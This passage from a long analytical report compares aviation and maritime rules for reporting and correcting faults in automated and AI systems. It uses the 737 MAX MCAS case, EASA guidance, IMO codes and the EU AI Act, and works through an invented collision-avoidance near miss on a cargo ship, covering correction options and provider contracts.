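The Ethiopian crew faced a false sensor reading and a continuous stall warning within moments of take-off. After MCAS pushed the nose down, they used the cut-off switches, as the directive required. But the tail was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air made it extremely hard to move the tail back with the hand wheel. The crew apparently turned the electric motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

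The directive did include a note telling pilots that they could use the electric controls to relieve the forces before switching the motor off, but a pilot could easily miss that the order mattered. Pilots were also not required to practise the failure in a simulator.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US and French investigation agencies agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board had already found in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' responses. Even if the agencies' objection is right, a trained crew's mistakes would show that the directive was too weak to justify months of further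 flights.

Voluntary reports did not change the decision either. In November 2018, a 737 MAX captain told ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The *Dallas Morning News* found the complaint in the public database after the second crash. The complaint would have supported a call for better training, but one pilot's opinion of a manual was unlikely to lead to a grounding.

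Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second accident, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and leaves pilots enough control to override it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

The case is worrying for AI because the MCAS fault was easier to diagnose than one in a trained model might be. Engineers could read MCAS's rules and explain the failure within days. With a trained model, they might have known after nine days only that the aircraft had pitched down in certain conditions, and not which other conditions would cause it. The cargo ship's operator contained its fault more cautiously, by taking the system out of use at night. Telling its remote operators to watch for vanishing boats would have carried the same risk the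 FAA took when it relied on human reactions.

### What EASA proposes for machine learning

EU aviation law has no separate reporting channel for AI, so a machine-learning system that fails on an aircraft comes under the same occurrence and defect rules as a faulty altimeter. EASA's AI work deals mainly with what designers have to prepare beforehand so that these reports contain usable evidence.

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance, which the agency does not treat as definitive, for AI systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Initially, EASA will not accept machine learning in items that need either of the two highest levels of design assurance, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

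The paper recommends that designers choose performance measures, target values, warning thresholds and review periods in advance. Suppose a designer expects a landing camera system to lose sight of the runway on one approach in 1,000, or about 20 times in 20,000 approaches. If the records show 45 losses, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the designer should investigate even if every landing was safe. This method can detect a gradual decline that no single crew would think worth reporting.

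The system should also check whether its inputs are within the operational design domain and its outputs are within performance limits, and estimate its confidence in those outputs. EASA acknowledges that the first check is much harder for images than for a few simple measurements. A program can easily detect that a temperature is outside its permitted range, but not that a picture of a wet runway at dusk differs in some important way from the training images.

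The results of all these checks should go into the record. The paper separates three uses for recorded data:

| Who uses the data | What they need it for | Crash-protected memory? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation using the system | To check that daily operations are safe and that mitigations work | Not required |
| The designer | To compare real conditions and performance with the assumptions behind the design | Not required |
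| Accident investigators | To reconstruct what the system received, what it did and how people interacted with it | Required on aircraft |

Data used for monitoring should show when a deviation happened, how severe it was, and the sequence of inputs and outputs during it and, where possible, before it. Investigators may also need voice recordings or images of what a person did at a workstation. The people entitled to the data should also get the tools for reading it, because an operator may otherwise be unable to open the files a provider hands over.

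The paper also distinguishes uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness such as sensor noise, some of which will always remain. This distinction could help engineers decide how to respond to an incident report. If the landing camera fails because its designers trained it on too few images of wet runways, retraining may help. If rain completely hid the runway, the designers probably need to add another sensor or tighten the operating limits.

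#### From guidance to rules

EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025. According to EASA's page, it responds to the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which don't cover incident reporting. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent and meant for all sectors of aviation.

More detailed rules for each sector are still to come, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards them. EASA has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. It took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

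A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September suggests that the subject is still unsettled. It lists questions that regulators might ask applicants, including how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An authority can reject a poor answer, but there is no binding AI standard yet for judging it.

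### Errors in air traffic tools

Under existing EU rules, air traffic service providers must plan their monitoring before they change a system. The safety assessment for the change must specify the criteria that will show whether the service remains safe, and the provider then monitors performance against them. The same rules apply to new AI tools and other equipment.

One example in the concept paper is a tool that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. Its errors are unusually easy to find. If it predicts that a departing aircraft will reach 20,000 feet in eight minutes, radar will show eight minutes later whether it did. The air traffic service can compare every prediction with the actual flight and look for patterns, such as poor predictions for one aircraft type or in hot weather. The same comparison isn't possible for a ship's detector, because nobody records the true position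 of every small boat.

A controller who sees a dangerous prediction can ignore it and separate the aircraft by other means. This prevents immediate harm but doesn't improve the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person overrides single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which developers use accumulated data to retrain or redesign the system. The controller's correction reaches the developers only if somebody records it. Regulation 376/2014 requires the controller to report the error within 72 hours if it posed a significant risk. Smaller errors may show up only in the comparison with radar.

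Since 2023, EU rules for air traffic equipment have allowed EASA to respond to a design fault by issuing an equipment directive, a counterpart to the airworthiness directive. The equipment directive obliges air traffic services to act on an unsafe condition. According to its terms of reference, EASA plans to amend these rules as part of its AI work.

The existing rules are weaker on how people use the equipment. The 2024 concept paper notes that the EU regulation on air traffic services does not require equipment designers to consider human factors, whereas the certification standards for large aircraft require designers to reduce and manage flight crew errors. An air traffic service could therefore meet its accuracy criteria with a prediction tool even if controllers misread the tool when they are busy.

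## How does shipping compare with aviation?

If the cargo ship had been an airliner, EU rules would have required its operator to report the event to the company that designed the aircraft, and an authority could have ordered a repair on every aircraft of the same type. Shipping also has long-established rules for reporting dangerous events to owners, governments and accident investigators, but a near miss can be reported to all of them without the maker of the faulty equipment hearing about it.

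### Four places a maritime report can go

In shipping, a remote operator reports to her own company first. The International Safety Management Code (ISM Code), which is compulsory for most merchant ships on international voyages, requires a shipping company to run a documented safety management system. Section 9 requires the company to have procedures for staff to report accidents, hazardous situations and departures from the rules, and to investigate and analyse what they report. The company also needs procedures for corrective action, including measures to prevent a recurrence.

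The company writes these procedures, so it chooses the form and the deadline. Auditors acting for the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, periodically check that staff follow the procedures. The cargo ship's company could satisfy an auditor by banning automatic steering at night. Section 9 doesn't require the company to tell the provider, so other companies might keep using version 4.2.1 at night.

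The flag state is the next recipient. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, the master or owner must report any accident or defect that affects the ship's safety. The report goes to the flag state or to the classification society that issued the ship's certificate, which decides whether the ship needs a survey. This is shipping's closest equivalent to an airline's defect report, but the survey assesses whether one ship should keep its certificate. A surveyor who later tests the collision-avoidance system in port will probably find nothing wrong with it.

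Accident investigators work under the IMO's Casualty Investigation Code. Since 2010, flag states have had to ensure an investigation of every "very serious marine casualty", meaning a death, the total loss of a ship or severe damage to the environment. The code encourages them to investigate lesser events that could yield useful lessons but does not require them to, so a near miss in which a boat passed 90 metres away may never be investigated. When there is an investigation, investigators may address a recommendation to a manufacturer, which can include an AI provider.

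When investigations do take place, they have mostly produced lessons for shipping companies. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the classification society DNV, describes an IMO analysis of 39 casualty reports. The major contributing factors involved management, risk assessment, safety culture and training. Probably few of those ships carried AI systems, so the analysis can't show what investigators would find on ships that do.

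Confidential schemes such as CHIRP take reports from people who would rather not go through their employer. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore* (2026) reported in August that Singapore was launching confidential near-miss reporting for its maritime industry. Singapore announced trials of autonomous vessels in its port at the same event. These schemes are good at warning other crews, but they cannot order anyone to change a product. CHIRP also has no equivalent of the penalty waiver that American pilots can get by reporting to NASA.

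### Who reports what in the UK

The UK replaced its accident-reporting regulations on 15 May 2026. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Marine Casualty and Marine Incident Reporting* (2026), a guidance note known as MGN 564, explains who has to notify the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

A "marine casualty" involves actual harm, such as a death, a serious injury, a collision or material damage to a ship. An injury is serious if it keeps someone from their usual duties for more than 72 hours or in hospital for more than 24. A "marine incident" falls short of a casualty but endangers the ship, a person or the environment, or would do so if not corrected. The note gives the example of a close-quarters situation in which somebody had to act urgently to avoid a collision, as happened with the cargo ship.

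The rules would apply to some invented events as follows:

| Event | Must anyone notify the MAIB? |
|---|---|
| A UK-registered cargo ship passes a fishing boat at 90 metres after an override | Yes. The master must, and so must the owner unless satisfied that the master has done it |
| The same system loses a boat three miles away, and nobody is in danger | Probably not, because this is an equipment defect |
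| The provider finds in its laboratory that version 4.2.1 loses small boats | No. Equipment makers are not on the list |
| A foreign cargo ship has the same near miss in a British harbour | Yes. Both the ship and the harbour authority must |
| A foreign cargo ship has it in UK waters, outside any harbour | The ship need not, but the duty does extend to Maritime and Coastguard Agency officials |

The second row is uncertain because the note exempts defects unless they are related to a casualty or an incident. Yet a detector that loses track of boats would endanger the ship if nobody corrected it, which is part of the definition of an incident. A master could therefore report the defect out of caution or, if busy, rely on the exemption. EU aviation law, by contrast, has a separate list of reportable occurrences and requires designers and manufacturers to report as well.

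The UK shipping rules are stricter than aviation's about how quickly incidents must be reported. The master must notify the MAIB as soon as practicable, by the quickest means available, and may not wait for the company to finish its own investigation. The MAIB runs a 24-hour telephone line for these reports. Failing to report without reasonable cause is an offence. The MAIB does not release a reporter's identity or assign blame in its investigations.

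Those involved must also preserve all relevant records and immediately save the voyage data recorder's data. That duty is broad enough to cover the AI system's recordings, although the Maritime and Coastguard Agency doesn't mention software or model versions.

Remote control complicates the question of who reports. The MASS Code, IMO's code for autonomous ships, allows a master to command a ship from ashore, but the master should be on board if anyone else is. On a crewed ship, the master, who has the duty to notify the MAIB, might therefore have been asleep when the remote operator turned the ship. The note places no duty on remote operators. Their company has to make sure they tell the master at once.

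### An earlier case of dangers missing from a screen

Shipping has dealt with a silent software fault before. Most large ships now use electronic chart displays instead of paper charts. Hydrographic offices supply the chart data, and the manufacturer's software draws the chart and sounds an alarm if the planned route crosses a danger. Around 2010, it emerged that some displays left out isolated shoals in certain display modes, or failed to sound an alarm for them. As with the fishing boat, the screen showed no sign that anything was missing.

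In response, navigational warnings advised crews to display all the chart data and check their planned routes by eye. IMO invited flag states to encourage ships to report anomalies, with enough detail about the equipment and charts to allow analysis. In 2011 the International Hydrographic Organization, which sets the standards for chart data, distributed a test file with two invented charts. A crew could load the file, check whether the listed dangers appeared and the alarms sounded, and send in the results.

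Nobody had a complete list of which ships ran which software, a problem that also affects AI. The test file got around this by letting each crew check its own display for the fault, regardless of manufacturer. Correcting the fault was still up to the manufacturer and the shipowner. IMO's *SN.1/Circ.266/Rev.1* (2010) called on manufacturers to provide a mechanism for maintaining the software. Owners had a legal reason to use it because a display that could not handle the current chart standards might no longer count as a substitute for paper charts.

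Such a file would be harder to make for collision avoidance. All official chart displays read data in the same format, so two invented charts could test every make. But ships have different cameras and radars, mounted at different heights, and a model may perform badly on another ship's recordings for reasons unrelated to the fault. A provider could still prepare a separate set of test scenes for each sensor arrangement it supports. If a set included the lost fishing boat, operators could test their own ships before they had a similar incident.

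### What became of the software guidelines

Updates can cause failures as well as correct them. *CIRM/BIMCO Pilot Project on Shipboard Software Maintenance* (Doherty, 2017) describes an engineer who repaired a dead radar by replacing a transistor and then installed the latest software. The radar stopped working again and needed a new magnetron, the part that generates its pulses. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, reports in *Industry Standard Software Maintenance of Shipboard Equipment* that ships have had complete blackouts after software updates went wrong.

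IMO's *Guidance on procedures for updating shipborne navigation and communication equipment* (2010) was an early attempt to set procedures for updates. Shipowners, equipment makers, service companies and classification societies began work on an industry standard in 2014 and published it in December 2017. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee later agreed to develop voluntary guidelines first and consider compulsory rules afterwards. In February 2025, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and four industry bodies adapted the industry standard into a proposal, IMO's *Draft guidelines for software maintenance of shipboard navigation and communication equipment* (2025).

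The responsible sub-committee agreed on a draft circular in 2025, according to the trade association British Marine, and the Maritime Safety Committee approved the proposed guidelines in May 2026. They appear as MSC.1/Circ.1704 in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The details below are from the 2025 draft, which IMO may have changed before approval.

#### How a fault would reach the manufacturer

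The draft has several provisions for passing information in each direction:

- User manuals should explain how a crew can report a software error or malfunction.
- A shipping company that finds a defect should give its service company details of the equipment, its connections, its configuration and its software versions.
- After a software update, the shipping company and the service engineer should each tell the manufacturer about any problems or possible improvements.
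- A manufacturer that finds that its software needs maintenance should inform service companies and shipping companies as necessary. The notice should include the affected versions and explain how users can check whether they have one.

These provisions are useful, but they leave a gap when a new fault first appears. The shipping company sends the details to whoever services the equipment, which may be an independent firm. The draft doesn't require that firm to forward them to the manufacturer before it has carried out an update. The draft also sets no deadline and doesn't require the manufacturer to investigate or reply.

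Under the draft, a manufacturer that does not know where its products are should pass the warning to the known purchaser. The purchaser of a collision-avoidance system might be a shipyard that delivered the ship six years ago, and the ship may have changed owners since.

#### The service report and the software log

After each update, the service engineer would complete an electronic report. The draft leaves the format open but requires the report to include at least the ship, the equipment and its serial number, the software version before and after, the times, the type of maintenance and the work done. The report must also record whether the equipment passed its self-tests and whether the engineer showed someone from the ship that it worked. The engineer and a company representative sign it.

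The report goes into an onboard software log that lists the current and previous versions for each piece of equipment. The company keeps these records for at least five years. For the cargo ship, an investigator could use the log to find within minutes when version 4.2.1 was installed and what it replaced, then look for earlier near misses on either side of that date.

The draft log records only who initiated an update and its type, such as a bug fix or a security update. For a learned system, it would also need the model version and the number of any incident report that led to the update. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell whether a "bug fix" dealt with the lost fishing boat or a spelling mistake in a menu.

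The proposed guidelines for remote updates would give crews more control than they may have now. The service company would need the shipping company's permission for remote access and the master's permission before each session, and the crew would have to be able to break the connection. The service company could not replace a model by satellite without the master knowing. However, the guidelines would apply only to navigation and radio equipment that comes under SOLAS, and companies could choose whether to apply them to anything else. An AI system sold as an optional extra might not be covered.

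### What the MASS Code adds

The non-mandatory MASS Code, in effect since 1 July 2026, covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). It can apply even to a ship with a full crew and a single automated function, such as collision avoidance.

#### Fallback states

IMO distinguishes the limits of a single system (its operational design domain) from the limits within which the whole ship can operate safely (its "operational envelope"). If rain pushes the camera system outside its design domain but the ship can still navigate safely by radar, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, for instance by slowing and holding its position. If the fallback fails, contingency plans apply.

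A ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, and raise an alert if it needs to enter one and can't. An operator could use these alerts to trigger incident reports, but the alerts would miss silent failures such as the lost fishing boat.

#### Companies and remote operations centres

The shipping company should extend its ISM system to cover its automated and remote functions, and check that its procedures for them work. A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. If a separate firm runs the centre, that firm can have its own separately audited safety management system to supplement the shipping company's. The two companies would then need to agree who investigates an event that began on the ship and ended in the control room.

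Under one provision, the company should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment if the assumptions behind an approval change. For example, IMO says that if a centre has approval for its remote operators to control one ship, adding a second may call for a review. The remote operator in the North Sea near miss was supervising two ships, so an investigator should find out whether the approval had allowed for that.

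#### New surveys after software changes

A ship should have an additional survey after major repairs or modifications to its automated systems. These may include repairs after a serious failure and updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software. This improves on the conventional rules because a software change can lead to another survey.

It is less clear whether retraining a model would count as a major modification. A retrained detector might be compatible with the other equipment, secure against attackers and free of software crashes, yet be worse at detecting wooden boats. The list of examples is open-ended, so a flag state could treat the change as major, but a provider could argue that it was routine. The mandatory version of the code would be clearer if it named changes in detection performance as a reason for a survey.

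#### No route to the provider

No provision in the MASS Code calls for incident findings to be sent to the company that supplied the system. The logging rules give flag states and investigators access to the logs. The maintenance chapter recommends having qualified people available to find the cause of a fault and correct it, but doesn't mention that they may need the supplier's help to do either. A chapter on software principles states that developers and others should have mechanisms for accountability throughout the software's life, but doesn't specify that anyone should tell developers about failures.

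The code supplements the ISM Code, so section 9 still applies and has the same gap. A shipping company that wants its provider to receive and act on reports has to require this in the purchase contract.

### The experience-building phase

IMO has agreed to collect experience with the voluntary code before it adopts a mandatory one. At the May 2026 session, the working group finished the code but ran out of time to plan this "experience-building phase". The committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112, in December 2026. The working group's draft instructions for that session include a framework for the phase, a reporting template with defined data fields, and specifications for a data repository.

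Governments and industry had already put forward several designs. Japan proposed a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. South Korea suggested three stages, modelled on IMO's experience with its ballast water rules. One Sea, an association of companies working on autonomous shipping, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making reporting too burdensome, and others pointed out that developing countries have few specialists to do it.

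The U.S. Coast Guard expected MSC 112 to finalise the framework, but no decision from the session appears to have been published by 5 December 2026. IMO plans to work on the mandatory code from 2028, using the results of the phase (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*). It aims to adopt the code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, but several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to DNV, IMO could adopt the code before the phase is complete.

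The phase is meant to improve the rules, so it won't necessarily help anyone correct a product. It could do both if the template included the model version, the conditions and any human override, and if providers could search the repository for their own systems. A provider could then find ten near misses with the same model on ships from ten countries in one place. DNV expects the phase to cover stakeholders' access to data, but IMO had not yet decided who would qualify. IMO also plans to revise its circular on reporting marine casualties and incidents, and could add the same fields there.

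### The two industries side by side

| | Aviation, mainly under EU rules | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected | Casualties and incidents. UK guidance exempts equipment defects unrelated to either, though SOLAS has its own duty to report defects that affect a ship's safety |
| Deadline | 72 hours to the organisation, then 72 hours to the authority | In the UK, as soon as practicable. Companies set their own deadlines for internal reports |
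| Content | Compulsory fields and shared codes | Varies by country and company. Voluntary guidelines set the minimum content for records of software updates |
| Recipient | Employer, then the national authority or EASA | Company, flag state or classification society, and national investigators |
| Route to the manufacturer | Airlines must inform the design-approval holder, which must investigate | No general duty to report incidents. Voluntary guidelines encourage feedback |
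| Power to compel correction | An airworthiness directive covers every affected aircraft of a type | Flag states can withdraw certificates and ports can detain ships. EU authorities can order recalls of certain equipment |
| Protection of reporters | The law limits penalties by employers and authorities. NASA's scheme adds a waiver | The MAIB and CHIRP keep identities confidential. Protection at work depends largely on the company and national law |
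| Public access | Directives, accident reports and NASA's anonymised accounts are public. The EU's database of occurrences is not | Many accident reports and CHIRP's anonymised accounts are public. Company reports are usually private |

Shipping is faster than aviation at making the first notification, at least in the UK, and roughly equal to it in accident investigation. The two differ greatly in how reports reach the manufacturer and in the power to order a correction.

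#### Why they differ

Aircraft of one type are nearly alike, so an authority can treat the design as one product with one responsible company, and expect a fault in one aircraft to exist in the others. Shipyards build many ships singly or in short series, and owners choose the equipment. Two sister ships may leave the yard with the same radar and have different ones ten years later. A fault may be in the radar, the software or the way the yard connected them, and no one company holds the approval for the combination.

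Government control is also more centralized in aviation than in shipping. The country that approved an aircraft's design takes the lead on its safety in service, and other countries normally act on its directives. In shipping, each flag state takes the lead for the ships on its register. If software version 4.2.1 runs on 300 ships under 15 flags, 15 governments could each have to decide what to do, most of them having heard of no more than one or two events. Classification societies work across flags and could spot a pattern sooner, but each has direct influence only over the ships it classes.

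The EU has partly adopted product-based control. Under its Marine Equipment Directive, manufacturers must correct or recall products that don't meet the requirements, and national authorities can compel them to do so. The directive covers only listed types of equipment on ships under EU flags, so it may not cover a new kind of AI system, and it wouldn't apply to equipment on a Panamanian ship.

#### What suits AI on varied ships

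In an AI system at sea, the model is like an aircraft type, since every copy of version 4.2.1 has the same learned weaknesses. The installation is more like a ship, since the cameras, radar and wiring differ from one vessel to the next. It therefore makes sense to borrow from aviation for the model and from shipping for the installation.

For the AI model, the features of aviation most worth copying are the operator's duty to inform the provider, the provider's duty to investigate and report, and a single authority that can restrict a version wherever it is in use. Creating that authority would need an international agreement, and the mandatory MASS Code is the obvious place for it. The operator's duty to inform the provider needs only a contract clause, so shipping companies could introduce it now.

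The shipping practices are better suited to individual installations. They are a log of what is on board, a survey after significant changes and a demonstration on the ship itself. An update that helps 280 of the 300 ships might cause false alarms on the 20 with an older radar, and an order to install it everywhere would make those 20 less safe. A better order would forbid using version 4.2.1 at night until the ship had passed a test with its own sensors. Ships with the older radar could then keep steering by hand until the provider had a version that worked for them.

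## How does a report reach the provider and become a correction?

Maritime law doesn't guarantee that the cargo ship's report reaches the provider, but a clause in the purchase contract can require it. Several people must then act on the report before any ship is safer, and any of them can fail to do so.

### Twelve steps

| Step | Who is responsible | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notify the provider | Operator | The report goes to a salesperson, or to the shipyard that fitted the system |
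| 2. Acknowledge | Provider | An automatic reply goes out on Friday, and no engineer reads the report until Monday |
| 3. Contain | Operator, with the provider's advice | Each waits for the other to decide whether the system is safe tonight |
| 4. Reproduce | Provider, with the operator's recordings | Engineers can't open the files, or they test another version |
| 5. Find other affected installations | Provider | The customer list shows who bought the system but not which version each ship runs |
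| 6. Choose a correction | Provider; the operator agrees to any limits on use | The provider picks whatever it can release soonest |
| 7. Test | Provider tests the model, operator tests the installed system | Both test only the scene that failed |
| 8. Obtain approval | Provider or operator applies; an authority or classification society decides | Both assume that the change is too small to need approval |
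| 9. Release | Provider | The release notes mention "improved detection", so crews don't know what has changed |
| 10. Confirm installation | Operator confirms, provider keeps count | A ship with a poor satellite link keeps the old version for months |
| 11. Tell the reporter | Operator, using the provider's findings | Nobody does |
| 12. Watch for recurrence | Both | The provider closes the case on the day of release |

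Some of these steps should start early. The shipping company ordered hand steering at 03:10, less than an hour after the near miss and long before the provider could have answered. The provider can also find and warn other affected ships before it has reproduced the failure, because it needs only the version number and the conditions to do so. An aviation authority could make such a warning compulsory with an airworthiness directive, but this provider can only advise its customers.

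The provider and the operator share the testing because neither can do all of it. Under the Bureau Veritas guidelines, the provider evaluates the model, and the operator then validates the complete system with real data from service, including checking that people can still override it. An update should go through every stage the original system did, starting with checks on data quality. In the sample maintenance record, crews received a briefing and a revised manual eight days before the new model went live.

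Telling the remote operator what the provider found also helps check the provider's work. She is the only person who saw the event, so she may notice if the correction addresses a problem other than the one she reported.

### What the AI Act requires

Four provisions of the EU's AI Act cover parts of this loop. They apply to a hospital's high-risk system but not directly to marine equipment, though a shipping company could copy them into a contract.

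Article 26(5), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act site, can require operators to report near misses. Operators must monitor a high-risk system as its instructions describe. If an operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", and suspend use. This duty doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt, so a hospital whose software almost hid a brain bleed might have to report it, even though the event isn't a "serious incident" under Article 73. The hospital would also have to stop using the software, which gives it a reason to decide that the risk was acceptable.

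After a serious incident, the operator must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. The European Commission's draft guidance treats 24 hours without an answer as failure to reach the provider, so a hospital operating the system could become legally responsible for reporting because the provider didn't check its messages.

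According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, operators. If a provider learns that its system presents a risk, it must investigate the causes immediately, together with any operator that reported the risk, and inform the authorities.

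The article sets no deadline for the correction and doesn't require the provider to show that the correction worked. The duty to correct also applies only when there is a breach of the rules. If a detector meets its documented accuracy but loses wooden boats, the provider could argue that it has to investigate but doesn't have to change anything.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*), so they can't simply wait for complaints. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

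Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires the provider's investigation after a serious incident to include a risk assessment and corrective action. Its rule about altering the system requires the provider to inform the authorities first, but not to get their permission. The Commission's draft guidance lists configuration changes, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools among the alterations to consider, so returning every installation to an older version could also count as one. Engineers can keep the original evidence intact by running their tests on a preserved copy.

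None of this shows an authority whether a tested correction reached customers. A provider could file its final report before any customer had the correction. The Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for the provider's initial actions and for root causes, but none for the corrected version number, the test results or the share of installations updated.

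### Six kinds of correction

| Correction | On the cargo ship | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Steer by hand in darkness | Takes effect within minutes | The weakness remains, and the remote operators have more work |
| Roll back | Return to the version before 4.2.1 | Already tested, and lost the boat in only 2 of 50 replays | Brings back whatever 4.2.1 corrected, perhaps including security holes |
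| Change a threshold | Display objects at lower confidence | Small and easy to reverse | More false alarms, and no help if the model gave the boat no score at all |
| Retrain | Train on more small craft at night | Can remove the weakness itself | Slow, and can make the model worse at other things |
| Change the interface | Sound an alarm when a nearby object vanishes | Also helps with losses whose cause nobody has found | Still relies on a person to react |
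| Add or replace a sensor | Fit a thermal camera | Supplies information that a dark picture doesn't contain | Expensive, and each ship needs the work done separately |

The choice of correction depends on where the fault arose. The replays pointed to the way version 4.2.1 handles camera data, and radar alone kept track of the boat in 47 of 50 runs, so a new sensor would be premature. If the cause is a programming error that pairs camera frames with the wrong radar sweeps, retraining would be a mistake, because the model might learn to compensate for the error and would then fail when somebody corrected it.

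A provider can combine several of these. For the cargo ship, it could sensibly ask the crew to steer by hand at once, roll back to the older version as soon as it has checked what that version lacks, and later release a corrected version with an alarm for vanishing objects.

### Why retraining on the failed case is not enough

If the fault does lie in the model, adding that night's images to the training data may teach it to keep track of this boat, in this rain and from this angle, but still lose the next one. Training adjusts a model's numbers until it makes fewer errors on its examples, and 40 seconds of nearly identical frames amount to little more than one example. The adjustment could depend on something incidental, such as the pattern of droplets on the lens. The model would still pass a replay of the recording, which is no longer a fair test once it has been used for training.

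*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured this problem in a model that answers questions about pictures. Training on the model's own failures raised its accuracy on spatial relations from 66.7% to 96.8% on independently labelled examples, so the repair was real. But testing on other failures exaggerated the benefit of selecting failures for training, which was 8.5 percentage points on that test and only 0.8 on the independent examples. Accuracy on relations between two images, which the training had not targeted, fell by 24.6 points. A provider that tested only on failed cases would have missed that loss.

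Training on more failures helps up to a point. In *FailPatch* (2026), adding 30 failed attempts per task to a robot's training improved its results by 9.25 percentage points over training without failures, but more than 30 added little. The shipping company can supply only one near miss, so the provider would need recordings from other ships.

The diagnosis also has to be right. *SafeFix* (2025) tested an image model called CLIP on photographs of faces. Red and yellow hair were both rare in the data, but only yellow hair was a diagnosed weakness. Extra yellow-haired examples improved accuracy on yellow-haired faces by 5.14%, while extra red-haired examples reduced accuracy on red-haired faces by 0.81%. In the ship's case, adding rainy pictures just because it was raining could likewise make the model less accurate. Bureau Veritas cautions that excessive or irrelevant training data can reduce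 accuracy.

A better approach is to build a family of cases around the failure. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) distinguishes four kinds, which could look like this at sea:

- positive: a different small wooden boat on another dark night, which the system should also keep
- negative: a patch of rain that produces a similar radar echo over empty water, which the system should ignore
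- boundary: the same scene with one decisive change, such as a floating log where the boat was
- stress: the same boat among six others, with glare from a harbour behind it

The training data needs the negative cases because a model trained only on missed boats can start reporting boats that aren't there. Engineers also need to know how far the weakness extends before they retrain the model. *Differences That Matter* (2025) uses a second model, an "auditor", to find related failures and turn them into training examples, though it describes training on failures as "intuitive but difficult in practice".

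None of these experiments involved a ship's detector, and their effect sizes won't carry over to one. The practical lesson is to keep some encounters out of the training data, including ordinary ones the old version handled well, and to test the update on those.

### When the provider bought the model

Suppose the provider licensed its camera model from another developer, which also sells it to makers of drones and harbour cranes. The provider can reproduce the failure and advise its customers, but it may be unable to retrain the model.

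Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that Article 73 of the AI Act does not oblige a provider's supplier to cooperate in an investigation, so any duty has to come from Article 25(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of supplied items. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so a provider that built on a free and open-source ship detector may have no supplier that is obliged to help.

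Suppliers can send information directly to the provider, or pass it along the chain from one company to the next. Schnurr favours the chain, and would limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. This is realistic, since a provider may not know who is further up the chain. But a report then moves only as fast as the slowest company and can lose detail at every stage. The research programme behind the paper had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, and large suppliers have an interest in a narrow duty.

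Schnurr also uses a distinction between "push" and "pull" from a white paper by Allison and colleagues, which is useful whichever route the information takes. The supplier should push news of updates and newly found risks without being asked, because the provider can't ask about a problem it doesn't know about. The provider should be able to pull logs and technical details when it investigates. The supplier should also pass on incidents from other products that use the same model. For example, if the model had failed to detect a small boat from a harbour crane in September, the ship's provider would want to know. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the provider typically can't access the logs, so the agreement has to grant access.

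An operator that has its own engineers retrain the model, instead of reporting the problem to the provider, may become the provider itself. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then share what it knows about the system's limitations and failure modes.

### What contracts must settle

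For the cargo ship, almost everything depends on the contract between the shipping company and the provider. It needs to cover at least five subjects:

- *Contact points.* Each side names a role, a deputy and a telephone number that somebody answers at night.
- *Deadlines.* The provider might have four hours to acknowledge an urgent report and until dusk to advise whether the system is safe to use. It should also owe a final answer, even if it decides to change nothing.
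- *Data access.* The contract specifies which raw recordings the operator keeps, for how long and in what format, and who pays to send them by satellite. It should also settle whether the provider may train on them or give them to the model's developer.
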